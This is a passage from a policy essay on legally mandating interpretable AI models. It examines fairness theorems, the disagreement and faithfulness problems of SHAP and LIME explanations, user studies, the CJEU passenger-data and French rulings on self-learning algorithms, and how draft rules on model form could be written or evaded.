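The circuits cover simple tasks, and explaining one circuit does little to show what the rest of the model might do. OpenAI has also trained "bridges" that translate between a sparse model and an existing ordinary one, which could eventually help people study models already in use. For now, a law requiring language models to be interpretable would effectively ban capable ones.

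### Simpler models and disadvantaged groups

Simplicity can also affect who benefits from a model. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, under certain assumptions, every simple rule for selecting people has a more complex alternative that is more accurate and better for a disadvantaged group.

They assume that an applicant's true merit depends only on recorded facts, so group membership makes no difference once those facts are known. Fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the facts that go with high merit. A simple rule uses only some of the facts and gives everyone who matches on them the same score, which is their average merit. The rule's efficiency is the average merit of the people it selects, and its equity is the share of them who come from the disadvantaged group.

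In a version of their example with illustrative numbers, a lender has 1,000 applicants, half from each of two groups, and almost nobody repays without both a clean record and a steady income.

| Clean record | Steady income | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group | Repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 360 | 10 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 90 | 40 | Almost never |
| No | Yes | 40 | 90 | Almost never |
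| No | No | 10 | 360 | Almost never |

Suppose the lender can make 100 loans and looks only at records. It randomly picks 100 of the 500 people with clean records. On average, 74 of them repay and 10 come from the disadvantaged group. A better rule would first accept the 10 disadvantaged applicants who have both a clean record and a steady income, then fill the other 90 places at random from everyone else with a clean record. About 76 borrowers would repay, and about 17 would come from the disadvantaged group.

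The theorem also shows that ignoring income gives the lender a reason to discriminate. When the lender looks at both income and records, an applicant's group adds no information about whether they will repay. When it looks only at records, 80% of advantaged applicants with clean records repay, but only 20% of disadvantaged ones do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment on laws that stop employers asking about criminal records, which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew significantly after the laws took effect.

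This is a good argument against leaving out relevant facts, but a weaker one against interpretable models. The better rule in the example is still easy to read. It does better because it puts disadvantaged applicants ahead of advantaged ones with identical facts, which American credit law forbids when the groups are races or sexes. The paper replies that the groups could be defined by something lenders are allowed to consider, such as where people live. Its general theorem covers any rule that ignores group membership and gives the same score to people of different merit, including many complex models.

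The theorem does not favour the most accurate model either. If a lender can make 370 loans, a perfect model would choose the 370 people who will repay, and only 2.7% of them are from the disadvantaged group. With the simple rule, 10% of the people chosen would be from that group. In the credit-card test by Blattner and colleagues, the unconstrained complex model also had a wider approval gap than the simple ones.

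### How large a gap matters

A lender or a court needs to know how a difference in accuracy would affect people, which benchmark rankings don't show. The earlier lender's scoring table had an error rate 0.4 percentage points higher than its trees, or 200 more mistakes over 50,000 applicants. Using the earlier figures for a $10,000 loan, each mistaken refusal costs the lender $1,200 and each default $6,000. The table would cost the lender between $240,000 and $1.2 million more, or $5 to $24 per applicant, depending on which kind of mistake it made. The lender might well spend that much on explaining and defending its trees.

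The same 0.4-point loss of accuracy would be harder to accept in bail decisions, where it would mean 200 more people wrongly jailed or released in every 50,000 cases. In the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI caught about 67 more of every 1,000 cancers, a gain few patients would give up for an interpretable model.

A difference in ranking may not change any decisions. In the FICO data, the additive model correctly ordered about 6 more pairs of borrowers in every 1,000 than XGBoost did. If both borrowers in a pair are well above the lender's cut-off, swapping them changes neither decision. A regulator should compare models at the cut-off the lender will use and count each kind of mistake separately.

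Two models can also be almost equally accurate and still treat many people differently. If the table is wrong about 9.0% of applicants and the trees about 8.6%, they could disagree about anywhere from 0.4% to 17.6% of applicants, or 200 to 8,800 people out of 50,000. Whether those people get the loan depends on which model the lender uses.

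## Whether explanations give regulators and users real understanding

If the lender keeps its 800-tree model for the extra accuracy, applicants and regulators will learn how it works mainly from post-hoc explanations. These help only if they describe the model accurately and people can use them. A scoring table always shows exactly how scores are calculated, but people may still misread it or trust it too much.

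### Two explanations of one refusal

Take again the applicant whose predicted risk of default is 14%, against an average of 6%. This time she has missed a card payment, missed a phone bill and just started a new job. To keep the arithmetic visible, let the model be a simple sum (the figures are illustrative):

risk = 4% + 6.25 points for a missed card payment + 3.75 points for a new job

The lender's data include phone bills, but the model gives them no weight. One borrower in five has missed a card payment, and exactly the same people have missed a phone bill. One in five has a new job, and having a new job is unrelated to missing either payment.

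SHAP compares predictions with and without each input, so it needs some way to fill in the inputs it leaves out. The usual version takes them from other borrowers at random, as if the inputs were unrelated. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites research showing that this gives inaccurate results when inputs depend on each other. That research proposed a conditional version, which takes the missing values only from borrowers who match the applicant on the inputs it has kept. The two versions divide the 8-point gap differently:

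| Input | Usual version | Conditional version |
|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment | 5 | 2.5 |
| Missed phone bill | 0 | 2.5 |
| New job | 3 | 3 |

A letter that gave one reason would list the card payment under the usual version and the new job under the conditional one. Both columns are correct. The usual version describes the formula, while the conditional version describes how much each fact reveals about the prediction. The phone bill reveals exactly as much as the card payment.

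The usual version suits a refusal letter better, since Regulation B requires the lender to give reasons based on factors it actually scored. But it tests the model on people who missed a card payment and paid the phone bill, a combination that no borrower in the records has. This is harmless with this formula. A set of 800 trees, however, might make strange predictions for people unlike anyone in its training data, and the explanation would reflect those predictions. LIME has the same weakness because it also alters inputs independently.

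Anyone who could read the formula would see that phone bills don't count. With the trees, people would have only the two explanations.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they often got conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers then compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on one of these, a seven-input version of the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for several defendants, meaning that inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

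Disagreement was generally at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, and stronger on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely. The researchers showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

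Recent work on finance finds the same problem. In a credit model described in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs, but LIME ranked home ownership first and SHAP ranked it eleventh. Since a refusal letter gives only a few reasons, a difference like that could change which reasons an applicant is given. These rankings are for the whole model, so explanations of individual decisions might agree more or less often. Even two versions of SHAP can disagree. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) applied two to the same fraud model and found a correlation of only 0.49 between their rankings, where 1 means identical order.

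*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across different models using Taiwanese credit-card data and found them stable for the strongest and weakest predictors but not for those in between. An applicant can therefore probably trust the top reason on her letter more than the third or fourth.

Developers can also reduce the conflict by training a model so that different explanation methods give similar results, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. The lender would then not have to choose between explanations, although similar explanations can still be wrong.

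### Testing which explanation is faithful

A regulator may be unable to settle conflicts between explanations by testing each one against the model. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test keeps only the inputs that an explanation names and measures how much of the prediction remains. Another removes those inputs and measures how far the prediction falls.

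Suppose a model adds 4 points of risk if an applicant has a new job, a new address or both, and 3 points for a missed payment. An applicant with all three gets 7 points. Keeping only the new job leaves 4 points, and keeping only the missed payment leaves 3, so "new job" is the better explanation by the first test. But removing the new job changes nothing, because the new address still adds 4 points. Removing the missed payment lowers the risk by 3 points, so "missed payment" is the better explanation by the second test.

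Shanklin and colleagues conclude that requiring explanations to be "faithful" is incomplete until someone decides what an explanation should state. They examine a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal letters, using a version of SHAP that compares the applicant with an approved one. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving each of the two factors 2, so a letter with two reasons names late payments and inquiries.

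Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the letter would give her no reason to check it. Regulation B does not specify how to divide a joint effect, so a lender could defend this letter. While such choices remain open, an interested party can choose or shape a favourable explanation. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) illustrates this with a lending example.

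A legal duty to explain decisions could close part of this gap by specifying how explanations must be calculated. A rule that allowed only models that add up separate points for each factor would remove the problem of joint effects, but someone would still have to choose which other applicant to compare an applicant with.

### What people can infer from an explanation

An explanation can be correct and still reveal very little about the model. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with every model that a loan applicant thinks the lender might be using and that fits the prediction she received. They then rule out the models that would have given her a different explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of decisions in other cases than the full set did.

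SHAP explanations are provably uninformative to someone who knows only that the model is a decision tree, which could be any size. They become informative if that person also knows that the tree has few levels. Counterfactual explanations are uninformative for smooth models in general, but informative if there is a known limit on how sharply the model's output can change.

Suppose the lender truthfully tells our applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. She pays off $1,100 to be safe. If the model can have any shape, she could still be refused at that exact amount, even though the explanation was true. If the lender also guarantees that less debt never counts against anyone, she knows that she will qualify, provided nothing else changes. A duty to explain is therefore more useful when the law also limits the model's behaviour, and this kind of limit is much less restrictive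 than requiring a ten-line scoring table.

The proofs concern what an explanation guarantees, but real models may behave sensibly most of the time. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) built prediction models from explanations of a black box. The black box ranked a pair of cases correctly 91.7% of the time, an interpretable additive model 90.0%, and the predictor built from SHAP explanations 89.5%. The SHAP explanations therefore carried nearly as much information about the task as the interpretable model did. The paper presents this as evidence for keeping the accurate black box and explaining it.

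That is encouraging for a regulator who wants a general picture of a model, but less helpful to an applicant who has one explanation and needs to know about her own case. More explanations wouldn't give her a guarantee either, because Günther and colleagues extend their result to any finite number of them.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Many scholars hope that explanations will help people challenge decisions. Suppose LIME indicates that our applicant would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. This looks like a mistake, and she might raise it with the lender. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) proves that she would have a weak case even if she were right that a larger loan shouldn't improve her chances. The conflict between the explanation and her intuition can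 show only that the model's estimates are wrong for somebody similar to her. The error may affect people who ask for larger loans, while her own refusal is justified.

Counterfactual explanations can do slightly better by showing a refused loan applicant that the model makes a wrong decision about someone similar to her, but they can't show that its decision about her is wrong. Nearly every model makes some errors, so the lender could admit this error and still refuse her.

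Freiesleben and colleagues identify other evidence that should change the lender's mind. The simplest is an error in the loan applicant's file, if correcting it would reverse the decision. The applicant might also supply a relevant fact that the model leaves out, much as a student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of the essay.

Disagreement among equally good models is a less obvious kind of evidence that a decision may be wrong. Suppose a lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices that its data can't settle, such as the random starting point. If 70 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve her, at least 30 must be wrong about what her recorded facts justify. If the lender picks one of the 100 at random, it has at least a 30% chance of using a model that is wrong about her.

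Our applicant's letter provides none of this evidence. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, likewise find that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. A letter about $1,000 of debt won't prompt anyone to check a wrongly recorded job. Like Babic and colleagues, Huang and Grote would let people test changes of their own, though only a limited number. A duty meant to help people contest decisions would need to include something like this testing, access to the recorded data and a chance to submit more. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably grants such rights already, but lenders may find them expensive and fear exposing trade secrets.

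A published scoring table would let a loan applicant check for wrong entries and missing facts herself. She still wouldn't know whether other, equally accurate tables would have approved her, so a lender restricted to readable models would have to disclose that separately.

### Guessing apartment prices with a readable model

The best-known experiments on whether readable models help people come from Microsoft Research. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues recruited 3,800 members of the public online for four experiments and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. In each group, some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions.

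Everyone saw the same apartments and, with minor exceptions, the same predictions, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. Definitions of interpretability often emphasise this ability, but it did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, these people followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. Following it would have helped them, because on average the model was more accurate than the participants in every group.

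The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the model's weights were less likely to correct the price than those who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

This probably happened because the weights distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and showing the weights no longer made a difference. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. People who saw the weights again did worse without the warning, but did about as well as the others with it. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights made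 the largest errors on ordinary apartments, which also suggests that they had too much to take in.

The participants were members of the public using one kind of model for one task, so the results may not hold for judges or doctors. But they are evidence against the assumption that requiring readable models will make users better at catching mistakes. A legislature that wants this benefit should also require tests with the intended users, and perhaps warnings about unusual cases.

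The experiments also offer some support for such a rule. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would get wrong because they had read its weights. An inspector could do the same before a lender or hospital used a model, and would have more time and a clearer purpose than someone making quick estimates.

### Recognising an unfair model

Extra information can also make a bad model look trustworthy. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate. The researchers showed 83 people eight candidates each, with varying amounts of accurate but mostly irrelevant detail.

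People who saw the most detail, including charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates, agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. Of the 28 people who saw the least, 12 noticed a problem with race or gender. That was a higher share than in the groups that saw more, but nobody fully worked out what the model was doing.

The researchers deliberately left out information that would have exposed the model, such as how much each input mattered, so the study doesn't show that SHAP or LIME would mislead people. But a company could likewise meet a loosely worded explanation duty with true statements that leave people worse informed. The duty should therefore require companies to disclose the decisive inputs and discourage them from padding their explanations. A rule requiring the company to use and publish a readable model would have exposed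 the study's model immediately, since its entire logic fits in one sentence.

People can also detect unfairness without understanding the model. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, gave 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard showing how a job-matching program treated different groups. Most correctly identified the group at the greatest disadvantage. Yet the median score on a test of their understanding of the dashboard and its measures was only 43% afterwards, up from 40% before. The employees did no better than the job seekers. For a regulator concerned mainly with discrimination, measured results may be more useful than an explanation. Verheyden and colleagues still recommend built-in checks on understanding before people use such a tool to make more important decisions.

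As with the apartment prices, people did better with less information in a small study of biased hate-speech detectors. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that they recognised bias better when an explanation showed only how much each word mattered than when it also showed whether the word counted for or against the prediction.

For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed explanations of a credit model to specialists in European data protection law and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The specialists found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and they did not agree that any one method complied with the GDPR. They judged explanations largely by whether they would help people exercise their rights. The sample is small, but if these specialists struggled, most borrowers probably would too.

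### Explanations with a stated purpose

Defenders of explanations can reply that much of this evidence relies on too high a standard, because an explanation can serve one useful purpose without conveying how the whole model works. The targeted summaries that Blattner and colleagues tested narrowed an approval gap even though they left most of the lender's model undescribed.

Stating what an explanation is for also makes it easier to choose between methods. Shanklin and colleagues argue that American refusal letters should compare the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because the letters are meant to show people where they fell short. If the purpose is to find mistakes in the data, the letter should name the entries whose correction would change the decision. In the earlier example, that would put credit history and credit use ahead of late payments. A letter meant to help people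 qualify next time should instead name changes they can make, so credit history would be less useful because it takes years to lengthen.

A regulator could check compliance with a duty written this way by taking 200 refused applicants, making the change described in each letter, rerunning the model and counting how many it now approves. A letter that only lists "principal reasons" would be harder to check, because the regulator would first have to decide which of the competing tests to use.

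The same discipline would help with a rule on the form of models. If the rule is meant to let applicants recalculate their scores, the regulator can give the published table to a sample of applicants and check whether they get the right totals. If it is meant to help loan officers catch the model's mistakes, the regulator should include known mistakes in a trial and compare officers who can see the points with officers who can't.

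## Whether a law can say which models are forbidden

Nobody had introduced a bill in the United States of the kind Rudin wants, but two European courts have barred certain algorithms from use in some official decisions. Both rulings depend on whether a model can change its own rules, which is different from whether people can understand it.

### The passenger-data judgment

Since 2016 an EU directive has required airlines to send their booking records to a police unit in each member state. The records include routes, payment details and luggage. A computer compares them with databases of wanted people and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out suspects the police don't yet know. In *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), the legal scholar Janneke Gerards quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger on a common drug-trafficking route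 who paid cash for a last-minute ticket. An officer must check every match before the police act on it.

A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's version of this law, and the Belgian Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice. Forget (2024) recalls in *A Challenge to Systematic and Undifferentiated Data Collection Through Strategic Litigation* that neither the group nor the Belgian court had raised the use of algorithms. The EU judges raised it themselves, in questions to the EU institutions before the hearing.

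In June 2022 the CJEU (2022), the EU's highest court, upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. According to paragraph 194, the word "pre-determined" rules out self-learning AI that can change how it assesses passengers, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review".

Paragraph 195 adds that if a program is so opaque that nobody can tell why it picked out a passenger, the officer's check may become pointless. The passenger may also lose her right to an effective remedy, because she can't show a court that the match was discriminatory.

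The officer's check matters a great deal. Forget cites Commission figures for 2019, when the computers matched 0.59% of passengers and officers passed on 0.11% to other authorities. For every 100,000 passengers, officers dismissed 480 of the 590 matches. An officer who knows that a passenger matched because she paid cash for a late ticket can look for an innocent reason, but an officer who is given only a score doesn't know what to look for.

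### A model trained once and then frozen

Suppose a police unit trains a neural network on past cases, has its officers approve it, and leaves it unchanged for a year. Read literally, paragraph 194 allows this network because it can't modify itself and its weights are fixed before any passenger books a flight. But the concern in paragraph 195 still applies in full, because fixing the weights doesn't make them easier to understand.

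Conversely, paragraph 194 would forbid a scoring table that anyone could read if the table recalculated its own points every night and no person reviewed the changes.

Commentators disagree about which paragraph matters more. In *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, Thönnes (2022) argues that the Court banned only some self-learning algorithms: those that change their criteria without human involvement, those too opaque for a passenger to challenge, or perhaps only those with both features. He warns that security agencies could get around the ban with "the right AI systems", for instance by involving people in the training. He and Niovi Vavoula call the exact scope of the prohibition "debatable" in Verfassungsblog's *Automated predictive threat detection after Ligue des Droits Humains* (2023). Gerards also finds the wording ambiguous and thinks it leaves room for machine learning under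 very strict conditions.

Others read the judgment more broadly. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, took it to mean that no black-box machine learning may score passengers (*Court ruling on passenger data*, a press release from the day of the ruling). Kuşkonmaz (2023), in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*, calls the judgment a "de facto ban" on machine learning wherever the technology denies people an effective remedy. She argues that choosing a model's inputs in advance doesn't make the rules it learns from them pre-determined. She also expects agencies to keep feeding their systems new data, but that objection doesn't apply to a frozen model.

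The judgment most plausibly requires a unit to freeze its model or review every change, and also to be able to explain the matches. Other parts of the judgment support this reading: passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, even if the police don't reveal them, and a court reviewing a decision must be able to examine the criteria and programs. A frozen scoring table would probably pass even if a computer had chosen the points, but a frozen neural network that nobody could explain would probably fail.

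A model trained on last year's cases and then frozen slowly goes out of date as people's behaviour changes. The CJEU requires regular reviews of the criteria, partly to reduce false matches, so somebody would have to retrain the model and approve it again.

It also suggests that officers draw on their experience of how suspects behave when they travel. Gerards doubts that this is much safer, since officers can stereotype people too, and their profiles may produce just as many false matches.

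An unexplained match can also occur without machine learning. Biltgen (2024), one of the judges in the case, recalled an earlier case in which Spain had automatically turned away relatives of EU citizens because their names appeared in a shared alert database. The database gave no reason for the alerts, and the Court found the refusals unlawful. Looking up a name is about as simple as a calculation can be, so no limit on the form of the model would have helped.

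### The French decision on self-revising algorithms

France's Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018) had already considered a law that let public authorities decide individual cases by algorithm alone. The law's challengers objected that a self-learning algorithm might revise its own rules, leaving the authority unable to say which rules it had applied.

The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards. The authority must set the rules in advance and tell the person that an algorithm made the decision. If she asks, the authority must describe the algorithm's main features, and if it can't do so without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. She can appeal to officials, who may not rely on the algorithm alone either. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

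The authority must also understand the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how the algorithm handled her case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

The French decision is stricter about secrecy than the passenger-data judgment and requires a more detailed explanation. But it applies only when an algorithm decides alone, so an authority can avoid it by having an official make the final decision. The passenger-data judgment applies even though an officer checks every match. A neural network frozen after training would not break the French rule against algorithms that revise themselves, but the authority probably could not explain it in the detail the Council requires.

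### What changed afterwards

In October 2023 the Belgian Constitutional Court applied the European judgment. Forget reports that the court prohibited the Belgian police unit from using machine-learning systems that could change the assessment without human intervention and control. This wording still leaves it unclear whether a frozen model is forbidden. The Belgian parliament amended the law in May 2024, mainly to address what police may use the data for, who may see them and how long the unit may keep them.

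Other countries have been slow to respond. In its *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, found "a substantial lack of implementation efforts" almost three years after the judgment. The board advised governments on what to tell passengers about automated processing but did not mention machine learning.

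It isn't clear that the Court's ban on self-learning models made any police unit give one up. Kuşkonmaz notes that the Advocate General, who advises the Court, had already said that the passenger system did not involve self-learning. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) found little public information about how the national systems work, including the Dutch one, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if a unit started using self-learning models. Whether units use them could soon matter more. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) describes a plan to give the EU's police agency much wider access to personal data, as part of a broader expansion of AI in policing.

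In France the law stood for the time being, so authorities could automate decisions if they met the conditions. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) covers a later dispute about secrecy, in which a students' union challenged the limits on access to the algorithms universities used to examine applications.

### Three drafts and five systems

Neither court tried to define which forms of model are too hard to follow. A legislature that wanted to do this for consumer loans could write the rule in at least three ways:

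- **Naming families.** Lenders may not use deep neural networks or boosted trees.
- **Capping size.** A lender's model may have no more than ten inputs and 100 adjustable numbers.
- **Requiring a workable calculation.** An adult with a pocket calculator must be able to work out an applicant's score from the published model within 15 minutes.

Suppose the legislature wants applicants to be able to recalculate their own scores and an inspector to be able to read the whole model. The following five invented systems test how well each draft achieves these aims.

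- The ten-line score is a longer version of the lender's scoring table.
- The large tree asks each applicant 12 yes-or-no questions about ten columns of data. The questions depend on the earlier answers, so the tree has 2¹², or 4,096, possible endpoints.
- The stretched linear model starts with the same ten columns and multiplies them together in every combination of up to five, allowing repeats. This produces 3,002 inputs, each with its own weight.
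- The tiny neural network has two inputs and two hidden layers, with three hidden units in all.
- The score fed by a language model has ten lines, one of which gives up to 30 points for how reliable the applicant sounds in her covering letter. A language model reads the letter and chooses the points.

Only the ten-line score and the tiny network achieve both aims.

| System | Should the law allow it? | Naming families | Capping size | Workable calculation |
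|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-line score | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Large tree | No | Allowed (wrong) | Forbidden | Allowed (wrong) |
| Stretched linear model | No | Allowed (wrong) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Tiny neural network | Yes | Forbidden (wrong) | Allowed | Allowed |
| Score fed by a language model | No | Forbidden | Allowed (wrong), if only the score counts as the model | Allowed (wrong), if only the score counts as the model |

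#### Naming families

This draft gets three of the five systems wrong. It forbids the tiny network, although anyone could do the arithmetic. For the applicant whose debt payments take 35% of her income and who has been in her job for eight months, it goes like this:

a = max(0, 35 − 20) = 15

b = max(0, 12 − 8) = 4

c = max(0, 0.2 × 15 + 0.5 × 4 − 1) = 4

risk of default = 4% + c = 8%

The risk starts at 4%. It rises if debt payments exceed 20% of income or the job is less than a year old, and the first percentage point of any increase doesn't count. The draft forbids this model only because the calculation has two hidden layers. The word "deep" would still let a lender use a single hidden layer with 100,000 units, but dropping it would make the rule worse by forbidding networks with one hidden layer too.

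The draft covers the language model only because it forbids lenders to "use" any deep neural network. The same wording would stop a lender from using ordinary software to read the figures on a scanned payslip.

#### Capping size

The cap does best on these examples, making one mistake, but only because it limits the adjustable numbers as well as the inputs. If it limited only the original columns of data, it would allow the large tree and the stretched linear model, because each uses only ten.

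A cap also forbids some models that people can read. The additive model that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records had 56 terms, far more than this draft allows, yet doctors could read and correct it. The cap would also forbid an 11-line scoring table, although it is barely harder to read than a ten-line one. Speed limits work despite being arbitrary in the same way, but sensible limits vary much more for models, since ten inputs may be plenty for a seizure score but too few for a mortgage decision.

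The cap also doesn't make a model sensible. A lender could lawfully use the rule from around 1980 that gave people fewer points once they had lived at an address for six months.

#### Requiring a workable calculation

This draft comes closest to stating what the legislature wants. It allows the tiny network and forbids the stretched linear model, which would take nearly 17 hours to compute at 20 seconds per multiplication.

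The draft gets the large tree wrong. An applicant answers only 12 questions, so she can find her own score in a minute or two. But an inspector who spent ten seconds on each endpoint would need more than 11 hours to read them all, and would still struggle to tell whether the tree treated similar people alike. The draft needs a second test for inspectors, such as whether they can find a few deliberately planted faults within a set time.

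The time limit is essential because, without it, a lender could argue that a person is "able" to work through any calculation that eventually ends. The largest Gemma 3 model needs very roughly 54 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. At one per second, a person would need about 1,700 years.

The regulator would also have to decide who takes the test. Analysts might be able to follow a model that most borrowers can't. Even people who can calculate a model's prediction may miss what is wrong with it, as some did with the apartment that had three bathrooms and one bedroom.

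All five systems would pass the courts' test on self-revision if their owners froze them, while the ten-line score would fail it if it updated itself every night. A legislature concerned about both opacity and unsupervised change would therefore need two separate rules.

### Relabelling a model

A lender could keep its 800 boosted trees under a law that allowed only linear models. The trees' prediction is already a sum of 800 numbers, one from each tree. The lender could store the output of each tree in a new column, calling the columns z₁ to z₈₀₀. Its model would then be

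ŷ = z₁ + z₂ + … + z₈₀₀

This is a linear model with 800 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and every applicant gets the same score as before. To prevent this, the law would have to count the steps that create the inputs as part of the model.

Disputes over labels have already arisen. Kuşkonmaz describes researchers who asked for details of the EU's planned system for screening travellers who don't need a visa. Frontex, the EU's border agency, denied that the system was AI. Frontex may be right, because hand-written rules could do the same job, but the researchers could not get the details needed to check. A law that depends on a label should give somebody outside the agency the power to inspect the system.

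Human review can also exist in name only. A police unit might let its model retrain every night and have an officer click "approve" each morning without looking at the changes. Neither court said how much review is enough. A better rule would require the officer to see what changed and what effect the changes have, such as how many of yesterday's passengers the new version would treat differently.

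A harder case arises when a unit trains a neural network in a laboratory, studies which passengers it flags, and has officers write the patterns down as fixed criteria. Gerards imagines an algorithm that links terrorism to late booking, frequent visits to the airport toilets and messages in a certain language. Once an officer had typed these in, the criteria would be short and readable and would not change on their own, but the unit might still be unable to explain why they indicated a threat. The passenger-data judgment may limit this practice, because it requires criteria to target people whom the police could reasonably suspect. For a lender, however, using an opaque model to find a readable one may be what the legislature hoped for. Jia and colleagues did much the same when they used TabPFN to improve an additive model.

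### Splitting a system in two

The lender whose score uses a language model's output can get around two of the drafts by saying that its "model" is only the ten-line table. It could also buy the letter ratings from another company, so that the opaque part belonged to someone else.

European data protection law has dealt with a similar arrangement, in which the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated scores and lenders used them to decide on loans. The rules on automated decisions might not have covered the agency's score, because the lender made the final choice. In March 2023 the Advocate General advised that the score itself counts as a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Mondaq's *The Advocate General on profiling in the financial sector* explains. Otherwise, according to Mondaq's *Advocate General opinion on automated credit scoring retention of insolvency data*, unlawful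 decisions could "escape through the gaps". The Court adopted the same test that December.

A model-class restriction could borrow this idea by covering everything between the raw data and the decision, whoever supplies it. Taken literally, such a rule would again forbid the software that reads payslips. The law could exempt parts whose output a person can easily check against the original. A clerk can do this with a payslip, but nobody can do it with a reliability rating of 22 out of 30.

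A regulator could measure how much the remaining parts matter. It could give every applicant the average letter rating, recalculate the scores and count how many decisions changed. If 180 out of 1,000 did, the language model would clearly be influencing who got a loan. If only two did, the regulator might reasonably allow it, provided those two people could ask for a review.

### Obsolescence and delegated standards

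Lists of model families go out of date quickly. If a legislature had banned boosted trees by name in 2016, when they dominated prediction contests, lenders could still have switched to TabPFN, which is now more accurate and harder to audit. A list of permitted families has a similar problem, because it excludes readable designs invented after the law passed. Measures that don't depend on the family, such as a time limit for applicants or opaque serial depth for language models, should last longer, although the right limit may still change.

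A legislature could set the aims in the statute and let an agency write the technical details. The agency could test a 15-minute limit on real borrowers, add newly readable designs, and close a loophole such as the 800 renamed columns without waiting for a new law. It could also set different limits for mortgages and seizure scores. The resulting rules would be much less crude than the three drafts.

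Delegation works badly if the details arrive late or not at all. The EU postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards weren't ready. *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (EUbusiness, 2026) reports that member states gave final approval to the changes in June 2026. The passenger-data judgment also left governments to write clear rules for reviewing matches, and Thönnes complained that he found nothing in it about what those rules should contain.

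A legislature could guard against delay by putting a simple default in the statute. Lenders might have to stay within the cap of ten inputs and 100 adjustable numbers until the agency issued its standard. After that, models within the cap would remain lawful, and larger ones would be allowed if they passed the agency's tests with applicants and inspectors. The pneumonia model would then have a way to qualify, and small lenders could avoid the expense of testing. Lenders with complicated models would want the standard finished quickly, since they could not use those models without it.

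The agency would still need instructions on nontechnical questions. Engineers can measure how long borrowers take to add up a score, but they have no special authority to decide whether borrowers should be able to do so, or how much accuracy lenders should give up to make that possible. If the statute leaves those choices to a standards committee, the companies that can afford to send experts will have a large say in them.

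## Whether a law can require interpretability during development

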